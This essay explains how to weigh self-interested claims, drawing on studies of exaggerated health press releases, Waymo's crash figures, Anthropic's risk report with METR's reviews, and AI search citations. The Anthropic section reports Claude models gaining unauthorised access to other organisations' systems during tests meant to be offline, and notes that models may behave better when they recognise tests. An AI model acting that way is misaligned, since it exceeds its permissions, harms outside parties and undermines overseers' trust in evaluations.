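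*The news value of Dutch corporate press releases* (2016) analysed 823 releases from 30 large Dutch companies to see what made editors choose one. Surprise, controversy, harmful consequences and a prominent organisation all made a release more likely to be chosen, as did certain topics, including financial results. These factors make a story interesting, but most have little to do with whether it is true.

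In 84 percent of Schafraad's articles, journalists had added new information, quotations or commentary to the press release, or worked it into a broader story. That is a much better record than in the South African sample, though reporters probably follow 30 of the largest Dutch companies more closely than they follow university research.

Whether journalists added reporting depended on the kind of news. Schafraad scored each release from 0 to 4 on several qualities. Each extra point for controversy raised the odds of added reporting by about 82 percent, probably because journalists wanted the other side's view. Each extra point for surprise lowered the odds by about 42 percent. Schafraad suggests that surprising news loses its value quickly, so journalists publish it at once. Each extra point for good news lowered the odds by 33 percent. The odds were 59 percent lower for online articles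 than for print.

Surprise makes a release more likely to get into the news and less likely to receive extra reporting when it does. The Litecoin release fits this pattern, since it was surprising, brought good news and went straight online. But data on Dutch corporate news from 2012 can't prove why so many newsrooms fell for it.

### What a model can infer from publication

Suppose a newspaper checks a share *c* of the releases that it would otherwise print, and that a check exposes a false one with probability *d*. The paper then prints false releases at only (1 − *cd*) times the rate of true ones, so the likelihood ratio of publication is:

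1 / (1 − *cd*)

In the Cardiff sample, 30 percent of the articles built on factual claims contained some visible corroboration. If we use that share as *c* and assume that a check catches 80 percent of false claims, the ratio is 1 / (1 − 0.24), or about 1.3. If such a newspaper ran Tarnbrook's battery release, the probability that the claim is true would rise from 43 percent to about 50 percent. If the newspaper checked every claim, the ratio would be 5 and the probability 79 percent.

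The calculation leaves out editors' preference for surprising stories. If that made them 1.5 times as likely to pick a false release as a true one, the ratio of 1.3 would fall to about 0.9. The 30 percent is also uncertain, since it excludes checks that don't show in the article but includes brief comments that may not have involved any checking. Still, the ratio should be close to 1 for a newspaper that often prints releases unchecked, however respected it is.

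A model that can read the article should learn more from what the reporter added. The Guardian based a story about a breast cancer drug on a press release from the drug's manufacturer, Novartis, and added a short quotation from an outside cancer expert. The expert's opinion has some value if the expert had looked at the data, but it adds no new trial data.

Reading the original research is a different kind of check. In March 2006 the British Medical Journal publicised a review of 89 studies that had found no clear health benefit from the omega-3 fats in oily fish. The Daily Mail's article closely followed a news agency story that nearly copied the press release. Of the many journalists who covered the story, only Nigel Hawkes of The Times appears to have cited the journal article. Hawkes could have caught a mistake in the release that the Mail would have repeated, but a mistake in the review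 itself would have appeared in both papers.

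## University press releases and exaggerated health news

University press releases also contain self-interested claims, because news coverage of their research helps universities compete for funding and talent. Unlike Tarnbrook's battery test, the research behind a university's release is usually in a published paper, so researchers can compare the paper, the release and the news story to see where a claim became stronger.

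### How researchers measured exaggeration

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known comparison, by a group of mostly Cardiff psychologists. They collected 462 press releases about health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the paper behind each release and 668 news stories about the same studies. Each set of documents took three to four hours to code.

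The coders scored advice on four levels, from none to explicit advice to the public. They scored causal claims on seven levels, but only for observational studies, which look for correlations without running an experiment. In the study's examples, "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is a correlational statement. "Might increase cancer risk" is stronger, "can increase" is stronger still, and "increases" is the strongest. For research on animals, cells or computer simulations, the coders noted whether the wording suggested the findings were about people.

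The coders counted a release or news story as exaggerated if it scored higher than the paper. For causal claims, they compared its headline and first two sentences with the strongest statement in the paper's abstract and discussion. This method measures how far a release or story departs from the paper, but can't show whether the paper is right.

The group later repeated the work on other releases. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, studied 534 releases from journals such as The Lancet, Nature and the BMJ. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, returned to the same 20 universities for releases from 2014 and 2015. The results, in percent, were:

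| Exaggeration | Source of releases | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Universities, 2011 | 40 | 58 | 17 |
| Advice | Journals, 2011 | 23 | 46 | 25 |
| Advice | Universities, 2014–15 | 51 | 49 | 60 |
| Causal claims | Universities, 2011 | 33 | 81 | 18 |
| Causal claims | Journals, 2011 | 21 | 80 | 26 |
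| Causal claims | Universities, 2014–15 | 27 | 82 | 16 |
| Animals to humans | Universities, 2011 | 36 | 86 | 10 |
| Animals to humans | Universities, 2014–15 | 21 | 72 | 9 |

The odds ratios in the 2014 paper, which describe the link between press releases and news, are easy to misread. Exaggerated causal claims appeared in 81 percent of news stories when the release contained them and in 18 percent when it did not, so they were four and a half times as common when the release exaggerated. The odds ratio for the same figures is about 20, because 81 percent is odds of about 4.3 to 1 and 18 percent is odds of about 0.2 to 1.

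The result for causal claims is the most reliable, because it was almost the same all three times. The result for advice disappeared in the 2014–15 sample, and Bratton and colleagues think this was partly because of how they defined exaggerated advice. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press officer added a sensible warning not to overindulge, the coders had to count the warning as exaggerated advice. Releases that made animal research sound like human research became rarer, probably because many universities had signed an agreement to be open about their animal research. Some press officers had previously left out any mention of animals to avoid drawing attention to the laboratories.

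Even for causal claims, the measured rate of exaggeration depends on which wordings count as overstatement. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, cite research showing that readers don't consistently rank "might cause" above "linked to", but do see "can cause" and "causes" as stronger. When researchers recoded the 2011 releases to count only "can cause" and "causes" as overstatements, the rate fell from 33 to 19 percent.

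### Whether releases cause the exaggeration

These figures are correlations, so they don't establish that releases cause exaggerated news. If a paper's results suggest a possible cure, a press officer could overstate them, and so could a journalist who never saw the release. A scientist who exaggerates to the press office may also exaggerate to reporters. Sumner and colleagues do have some reason to suspect the releases, since news stories often repeat quotations and facts from them.

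An experiment can separate these explanations. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of 312 draft releases from nine British press offices. For one group of drafts, the researchers suggested wording that matched the evidence: "may" or "linked" for observational studies, and direct causal wording for experiments. For a second group, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group received both suggestions, and a control group received only a change of synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any suggestion. Coders who didn't know which release was in which group then read 2,257 news stories.

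The randomly assigned groups differed very little. News headlines matched the evidence 56 percent of the time when the researchers had suggested better wording, and 52 percent when they hadn't. That difference was statistically significant, but it came from the releases that received both suggestions, whose headlines matched 62 percent of the time. When releases received only the wording suggestion, the figure was 49 percent, slightly lower than in the control group. The main claims in the stories matched the evidence 62 percent of the time with the wording suggestion and 60 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

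The trial produced only a small difference between the two groups of releases, because many press offices were already writing cautiously and they rejected a good share of the suggestions. Release headlines matched the evidence 76 percent of the time with the suggestions and 70 percent without them. When Adams and colleagues instead grouped releases by their final content, 60 percent of news headlines matched the evidence when the release headline did, and 32 percent when it didn't. This second comparison is not randomised, so it is again only a correlation.

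The two methods give roughly consistent results for the explanatory sentences. Such a sentence appeared in 40 percent of releases with the suggestion and 17 percent of those without it, a gap of 23 points. In the news, the figures were 15 and 10 percent, a gap of 5 points. If the suggestion caused both gaps, about 22 percent of the added sentences (5 in 23) carried through to the news, close to the 20 percent found by grouping releases according to their final text. The 5-point gap was not statistically significant, however, so the trial makes it plausible that releases shape the news but does not measure the effect well.

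Exaggeration doesn't seem to get a university much more coverage. In the trial, 55 percent of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful wording. Bratton and colleagues describe an experiment in which trainee journalists were no more likely to choose a release with a stronger causal claim. They also report a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, so the question isn't settled.

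### Turning papers and releases into a test

Researchers can also use each set of documents to test a language model, because human coders have already recorded whether the release exaggerated. In *Source Attribution* (2020), MacLaughlin, Wihbey and colleagues used pairs of releases and articles for another purpose, training models to identify which sentences of a story came from the release. In *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (2021), Wright and Augenstein built their test from the coding of the 2011 and 2014–15 university releases. The model is given the main conclusion of an abstract and the matching sentence from the release, and must classify whether the release exaggerates, downplays or keeps the strength of the claim.

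The right answer for each pair depends on where the press release and the abstract fall on a shortened scale with four levels: no relationship, correlation, conditional causation and direct causation. A release exaggerates if it is on a higher level than the abstract. Of the 663 pairs, 406 had releases that matched the abstract's strength, 144 had releases that exaggerated it and 113 had releases that downplayed it.

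Wright and Augenstein scored models by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each of the three labels and averages the results. A model that always answered "same" would be right about 61 percent of the time but score only about 25 out of 100, because it would score zero on the other two labels. A small language model scored 47 when it compared the two sentences directly, and 61 when it rated each sentence separately and software compared the ratings. It performed worst on direct causal claims, especially at distinguishing them from conditional ones. This is a serious weakness because an exaggeration often consists only of changing "may cause" to "causes."

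People find these judgements difficult too. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, had people with relevant degrees label 800 findings from papers and the matching sentences from news stories or tweets. The type of relationship, such as correlation or causation, changed in 54 percent of pairs. But agreement between labellers was only 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of those changes probably reflect how labellers differed, not how the claims did. The best models scored 58 for causality, and models trained for the task beat language models given only a few examples in a prompt.

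Both tests measure the release against the paper, but papers can contain exaggerated claims too. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) reports that 31 percent of 81,132 conclusions contained a causal claim. Bratton and colleagues (2020) found one in about 40 percent of 168 papers. Among the remaining papers, 28 percent of the releases issued in 2014 added a causal claim. At those rates, about 40 of 100 such papers would already overstate their evidence, and the press office would add an overstatement to about 17 more. A model that only compared the release with the abstract would miss the 40. To address this, James, Xiao and colleagues trained a model in *RIGOURATE* (2026) to find the evidence inside a paper and score how far each claim goes beyond it.

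### How newer models handle overstated research

No model from 2025 or 2026 seems to have a published score on Wright and Augenstein's test. Research on related tasks suggests that recognising an overstatement and resisting it are different abilities.

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 models, all from 2024 or earlier, the abstracts of 30 cancer trials. The trials' main results were not statistically significant, but the abstracts made the treatments sound beneficial, which researchers call spin. Each abstract also had a version that experts had rewritten without spin. When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67 percent of the time on average, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 97 percent of the time.

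Yun and colleagues then asked the models to rate the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. Spin raised the models' ratings by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 for human experts in an earlier study. Even for models that were good at spotting spin, ratings rose more than the experts' did. Asking a model to look for spin before rating the treatment cut the effect to 1.14 points. This instruction helped less in a second test, with 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine.

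Models can also exaggerate research when they rewrite it. Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, asked three models to write news headlines for 1,000 abstracts about meaningless correlations. Between 17.5 and 35.4 percent of the headlines made a causal claim, sometimes a hedged one. An earlier study found a rate of 22 percent in releases written by people, but those releases were about real research, so the comparison is loose. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared chatbots' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries people wrote for a medical journal's news service. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the chatbots' summaries.

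The publicity for that study is an example of a claim changing on its way to the news. Peters and Chin-Yee counted "generalized" conclusions, broad statements that may or may not be accurate. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reported "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 percent of cases. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* said summaries from newer models were "up to 73% more likely" to overgeneralise. That is a different claim, because if the original articles overgeneralised 20 percent of the time, a rate 73 percent higher would be about 35 percent.

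A model also can't easily judge the strength of evidence from a single sentence. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, gave 22 open-weight models medical claims without the studies behind them and asked how strong the evidence was. Their answers were no better than chance. A simple statistical tool that read the models' internal activity did better, but mostly by picking up on wording. A press office chooses its own wording, so a model that relied on wording would be easy to mislead. Giving the model the paper, or at least a description of the study's methods, is safer.

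### Lowering the claim instead of rejecting it

In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, Wright (2022) argues that labelling scientific claims true or false misses the subtle ways they change. Suppose, for example, that researchers survey 2,000 office workers once, asking how much wine they drink and how stressed they feel.

| Text | Wording | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Wine consumption was associated with higher stress scores. | Correlation |
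| University's release | Drinking wine can raise stress levels, scientists find. | "Can cause" |
| News headline | Wine causes stress | Direct causation |

The release and the headline both claim more than the survey supports, since it can't show whether wine makes people stressed, stress makes people drink more wine, or long working hours cause both. But they contain a finding that is probably right.

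In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible links like this one, the first thing causes the second in 100, the two are correlated for some other reason in 400, and they are uncorrelated in 500. A survey that detects 80 percent of real correlations and wrongly reports a correlation in 5 percent of the other cases will report 80 causal links, 320 other real correlations and 25 false ones, or 425 in total. If the release reports the survey's result correctly, the chance that wine drinkers are more stressed is 400/425, or 94 percent, and the chance that wine raises stress is 80/425, or 19 percent.

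A model that accepted the headline would be far too confident about the cause. If it rejected the release because universities exaggerate, it would discard a correlation that is very likely real. It should instead claim only what the study supports: "In one survey, office workers who drank more wine reported more stress, but the survey can't show why." Ten newspapers repeating the headline wouldn't change this answer, just as several publications from one clinical trial don't count as several trials.

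The university's reputation is a good reason to believe that the survey took place and the release gives its numbers correctly. It is a much weaker reason to believe the word "can", since leading universities added such overstatements fairly often. But a model shouldn't automatically weaken every claim. In Wright and Augenstein's pairs, which cover both experiments and observational studies, releases downplayed the abstract almost as often as they exaggerated it. If the researchers had randomly assigned workers to drink wine or grape juice, "wine raises stress" might be a fair summary.

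A press release often contains the details a model needs to check its claims. For example, the notes under BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) give the paper's title, journal and identification number, and link to a labelling system for press releases. A model with a search tool could use these to find the paper and check how the researchers did the study. If it can't open the paper, it can look in the release for words such as "survey", "randomised" or "mice", and limit its answer to what that kind of study can show.

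## Waymo's crash figures and Anthropic's risk report: weighing an interested claim

Readers can usually check a university's press release against the paper, but a company's claim about its own safety often rests on records that only the company holds. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says that its driverless cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), published in Fortune, reported the figure alongside the news that California had barred the cars from freeways. Waymo plainly benefits if people believe this figure, but the figure is much better supported than Tarnbrook's battery test.

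### Where the 82 percent comes from

The crash counts come from reports that companies running automated vehicles must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Waymo lists the reports it used so that other researchers can repeat the calculation. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the benchmark rate.

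Nobody requires companies to report how far their cars drive, so the mileage is Waymo's own figure. But to get this result with cars that crashed as often as human drivers, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold or keep about 840 injury crashes out of the federal reports.

The human benchmark leaves more room for judgement. Waymo starts from crashes recorded by the police, then raises the human rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74 percent. Waymo also weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which raises the human rate further if those are busier districts, where crash rates are generally higher. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), the company introduced this weighting in late 2024,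 along with a change that worked against it, counting injuries of unknown severity.

Crashes that set off an airbag are a useful cross-check, because Waymo makes no correction for unreported ones. Those were also 82 percent rarer.

Waymo's researchers have published their method in journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 56.7 million miles. Peer reviewers can object to a bad benchmark, but they don't normally audit a company's vehicle logs.

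### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers, has done its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of using Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers.

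The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. That figure is based on only 14 crashes, and the severity of seven others was unknown. Even if all seven had caused injuries, the rate would still have been about 72 percent lower.

The IIHS study and Waymo's analysis are only partly independent. Both use crash reports that Waymo filed and mileage that Waymo published, so an error in those data would affect both studies. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist for such studies. But they chose their own human benchmark and decided for themselves which crashes to count. Insurance claims are a different kind of record, since people who blame Waymo for an injury have a strong incentive to file one. Waymo cites a study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles.

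The analyses disagree about some cities. In Austin, Waymo reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 4 percent above that of human drivers, based on a relatively small sample. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes, its best result in any city, while IIHS found a 35 percent reduction in all crashes that a person would report, compared with 76 percent in Phoenix. The figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, but the benchmark probably matters too. IIHS compared Waymo's cars, which drove mostly within the city, with drivers across an urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark is matched to where its cars drive in the city.

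Some coverage of the IIHS study adds no evidence. Safe Home Alabama (2026), a state government site, reprints the opening of the institute's announcement word for word.

Most of the criticism concerns what the comparison means. Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that human drivers are far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a fleet safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. They also note that about half the Waymo cars in their sample had no occupants to injure. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may not reflect how today's cars perform.

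### What the figure leaves out

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year.

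The ban doesn't contradict the 82 percent figure, which covers only surface streets. Even if the figure included freeways, it would leave out these incidents, because it counts only crashes that cause injuries and Waymo says these caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo also gives no separate figure for deaths, because it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

If someone asks a language model whether Waymo's cars are safe, it can include what both the company and the regulator have found. It can answer that the cars have had far fewer injury crashes on city streets than the average human driver, according to both Waymo and IIHS, and that California barred them from freeways after several drove into roadworks.

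### The likelihood ratio of an interested claim

As with Tarnbrook's release, the likelihood ratio of an interested claim is the chance that the speaker would publish it if it were true, divided by the chance that they would publish it if it were false. The table shows three statements from an invented robotaxi company. The numbers are illustrative, and the reader starts with a 20 percent belief that each statement is true.

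| Statement | Chance of publishing it if true | Chance of publishing it if false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our cars are safer than human drivers", with no data | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| The same claim, when regulators and insurers hold crash records | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 69% |
| "Our cars sometimes drive into roadworks" | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 88% |

The company wants people to think its cars are safe just as much whether or not outsiders hold the records, so the ratio rises from 1.5 to 9 only because a false claim has become riskier. Waymo's 82 percent figure is in this position, at least for the crash counts.

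The statement about roadworks is an admission against interest, as a statement from Tarnbrook that its battery catches fire would be. Most companies with such a fault would not disclose it, so the chance of publishing the statement is only 0.3 even if it is true, but it is still the strongest evidence in the table.

An admission supports only what the speaker admits. A company may admit a small fault to make its other claims more believable, or because a newspaper was about to reveal it. Readers also have to identify the speaker's interest correctly. A company raising money for a new roadworks sensor, for example, might gain from telling investors that its cars have trouble with roadworks.

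### Selective disclosure, silence and penalties

A company can publish a misleading claim without lying. Suppose its cars are no safer than human drivers, but it compares them on 20 separate measures, each with a 5 percent chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, close to the 0.6 in the table. If the company had committed to a single measure beforehand, the chance would be 5 percent. Waymo has reduced this problem by publishing its benchmarks and updating the same main measures as its mileage grows. It has also published a benchmark for fatal crashes that it can't use yet.

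A company's silence also has a likelihood ratio. In the case where outsiders hold the records, the company stays silent 10 percent of the time if its cars are safer and 90 percent of the time if they aren't. The ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which would cut the reader's probability that the cars are safer from 20 percent to under 3 percent. Silence about roadworks is much weaker evidence. Its ratio is 0.7/0.99, or 0.71, because most companies with the fault would also say nothing.

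In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, those with the best products will do so. Buyers will then think less of everyone who stays silent, which gives the best of the remaining sellers a reason to disclose too, and so on until only the worst are silent. The argument fails if proof is costly or if buyers don't know whether a seller has anything to disclose. Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Some suspicion is fair, but a small company might want to hide the size of its fleet from rivals.

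Penalties deter false claims only if someone might discover them. If a lie would earn a company $10 million but cost it $100 million when exposed, the company gains on average at a 5 percent risk of exposure and loses at a 20 percent risk. Even when the law requires a company to report, it may leave things out. In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian, and NHTSA later found that Cruise hadn't fully reported the crash. Teoh and colleagues list the crash as one of two that ended robotaxi programmes.

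Economists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it takes no money or effort and nobody can verify it or punish the sender. A Waymo spokesperson told Sataua that "safety is at the foundation of everything we do". A company with dangerous cars would be about as likely to say this, so it is almost no evidence that Waymo's cars are safe. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and listener want similar things. For example, Waymo has no reason to mislead passengers about which cities it serves.

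### Anthropic's "low" risk and METR's review

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also makes safety claims about its own product, but outsiders can check much less of the evidence. In August 2026 it concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, was low.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes the change from "very low" to "low", and that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous uses. Readers can believe the disclosure much more readily than the claim that the remaining risk is low.

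Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, as part of its case, that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments for this, and Anthropic says each shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on earlier models, deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of those models. Four moderate arguments can together make a strong case if they could fail independently. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If models behave better when they recognise a test, several of the arguments could fail together.

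METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models had limited capabilities, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

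How long the conclusion holds depends on why METR agreed with it. If a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do great harm, its successor may gain that ability and no longer be safe. The review concerned Anthropic's models as of July 2026, so a language model shouldn't repeat "METR agreed that the risk was low" as if it applied to every later Claude model.

METR's agreement also adds limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, contributing expert judgement but no new data. By Goldman's test, their agreement supports a low risk only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if the risk were higher. They weren't confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. If METR would have agreed 90 percent of the time with a low risk and 60 percent of the time with a higher one, its agreement has the same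 likelihood ratio as an unchecked boast, 1.5.

METR's criticisms of Anthropic deserve more weight than its approval, because its ties to people at AI companies could make it go easy on Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent, and quotes its own statement that some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a research centre with people from AI labs. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the October review. METR reports that the company made no redactions and that none of the conclusions changed, but reviewers who know about a veto may soften a draft before anyone else sees it.

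The reviewers could read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November METR described a similar gap in what Anthropic had published about AI speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. "Not yet 2" was accurate as a central estimate, but "about 2" would have told readers more. METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed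 an early warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about the speed-up. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, so readers shouldn't assume that the hidden evidence is damning, but they can't count it in Anthropic's favour either. METR says that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

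Sometimes an admission and an interested claim appear in the same document. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one case, which staff found while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported finding no other incident as serious.

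A reader can be almost certain that the four incidents happened. Anthropic had little to gain by inventing them, and the affected organisations, which it had notified, could have contradicted it. The claim that there were no others is less certain, because it favours the company and few outsiders can check it. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the search had flagged.

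### When the speaker is the model's own maker

Claude has a further problem in judging Anthropic's claims, as GPT does with OpenAI's and Gemini with Google's. The developer chose the model's training text and decided which answers to reward. If the model comes out of training with a good opinion of its developer, that opinion may just reflect the developer's own view, so it shouldn't count as a second source.

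The *Risk Report* includes a section with Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review could help by finding a gap in the reasoning that people could then check. Claude's approval would add very little evidence that the assessment is sound, because a Claude with a hidden fault or a bias towards its maker would probably approve too.

A model can guard against bias by swapping the names. If Claude would say of a rival's report that the developer rated the risk as low, and that an outside evaluator agreed but found the evidence inadequate, it should describe Anthropic's report the same way and mention that Anthropic made Claude. Being harsher on Anthropic to look impartial would also fail this test.

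### Wikipedia's rules on company sources

Wikipedia's policy *Verifiability* lets editors cite a company's own publications for information about the company, provided the material isn't unduly self-serving or exceptional and doesn't make claims about other parties or unrelated events. There must also be no reasonable doubt that the material is authentic, and the article can't rest mainly on such sources.

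A separate guideline, *Notability (organizations and companies)*, helps editors decide whether a company should have an article. It requires independent coverage, meaning that the author has no stake in the company and the content includes original analysis, investigation or fact-checking. A newspaper article that only rewrites a press release fails the content requirement, even if the newspaper is independent.

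Under these rules, an editor could cite Waymo for the cities it serves and, with attribution, for its mileage. The 82 percent figure is self-serving and involves a claim about other people's driving, so an outside source such as the IIHS study would be better. The paper by Kusano and colleagues appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but it isn't independent, because Waymo's researchers wrote it. Fortune's article is an independent source for the regulator's decision and Reimer's criticism, but not for the percentages it repeats from Waymo.

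An editor could cite Anthropic to show that it rated the risk as low, but not to show that the risk is low. Its admission that it missed some transcripts is easier to use because it isn't self-serving, and a company is much more likely to make such an admission if it's true than if it's false. METR's review clearly contains its own analysis, but Gyges's objections raise doubts about whether the reviewers are independent enough. Editors would probably reject Gyges's newsletter as self-published, even though its evidence about METR's social ties comes from METR.

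Wikipedia's rules are cruder than a likelihood ratio, partly because they govern what an encyclopedia can print, not how probable a claim is. They give an editor little reason to treat Waymo's 82 percent figure differently from a competitor's boast without data, although anyone can check Waymo's crash counts against federal records. A model can use Wikipedia's distinction between what a company says and what is true, but it should also consider who could have shown the company's claim to be false.

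### Whether discounting by motive ignores the argument

Discounting a claim because of the speaker's motive can look like a fallacy, since an argument's quality doesn't depend on who makes it. A reader who dismisses Anthropic's 186-page report because Anthropic wrote it has learned nothing about whether the report is right. Critics have motives too. Streetsblog campaigns for streets with fewer cars, and newsletter writers can gain subscribers by attacking a famous company.

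An institution's motive matters for its testimony, meaning the parts of its case that a reader has to take on trust. Waymo's mileage is testimony, but anyone can check its division of crashes by miles. A reader who downloads the federal reports and counts the crashes no longer has to trust Waymo's count either, so Waymo's motive then matters only for the mileage.

Motive also matters when a reader can follow an argument but can't see what evidence the author left out. A company with many researchers can make a persuasive case for a false conclusion by choosing its evidence carefully, so the reader has to ask how likely such a persuasive case would be if the conclusion were false. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that readers of the public version couldn't see.

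## Press releases in AI search answers

Someone who asks ChatGPT or Google's Gemini about Waymo usually reads a short answer rather than Waymo's own reports. These AI search tools retrieve web pages and cite a few of them in the answer. Publicists want their clients to appear in these answers, and a trade called generative engine optimisation has developed to help them. That trade also produces most of the figures on how often press releases appear in the answers.

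### How often AI tools cite press releases

One of the most detailed counts is BuzzStream's *The Role of News Publications in AI Citations [New Data]*. BuzzStream sells software to publicists, and its partner Citation Labs supplied the data from its own citation-tracking tool. In the week starting 27 January 2026, they put 3,600 prompts about major brands in ten industries to ChatGPT, Gemini, and Google Search's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The prompts asked for general information, compared two brands ("Is Sony better than Bose?") or asked what a company was known for.

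News publications received 14 percent of the answers' 4 million citations. Press releases on syndication sites such as Yahoo and MSN received 0.04 percent, or about 1,600 links. Companies' own newsrooms received 2.98 percent overall and 18.15 percent on ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore supplied at most a sixth of the citations, so the overall averages mostly describe Google's tools.

Other companies that sell publicity services have published their own counts. Notified reported its count in *More Than 99% of GlobeNewswire Press Releases Are Cited* (2026). It operates GlobeNewswire, the distributor that carried the Litecoin hoax. Muck Rack, which sells software to publicists, released *What is AI Reading?* (2025) and an update, *Earned Media Consistently Drives AI Citations, Holding at 84%* (2026). PR Daily's *Updated data gives new peek into what’s fueling AI search today* gives the update's figure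 for press releases. The media-monitoring company Meltwater (2026) publishes monthly counts, and the trade site Everything-PR ran *Press Release Retrieval Study 2026* (2026).

| Source | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuzzStream | 4 million citations, early 2026 | Releases on syndication sites | 0.04% of citations |
| | | Pages on distributors' own sites | 0.21% |
| | | Releases and news on companies' own sites | 2.98% |
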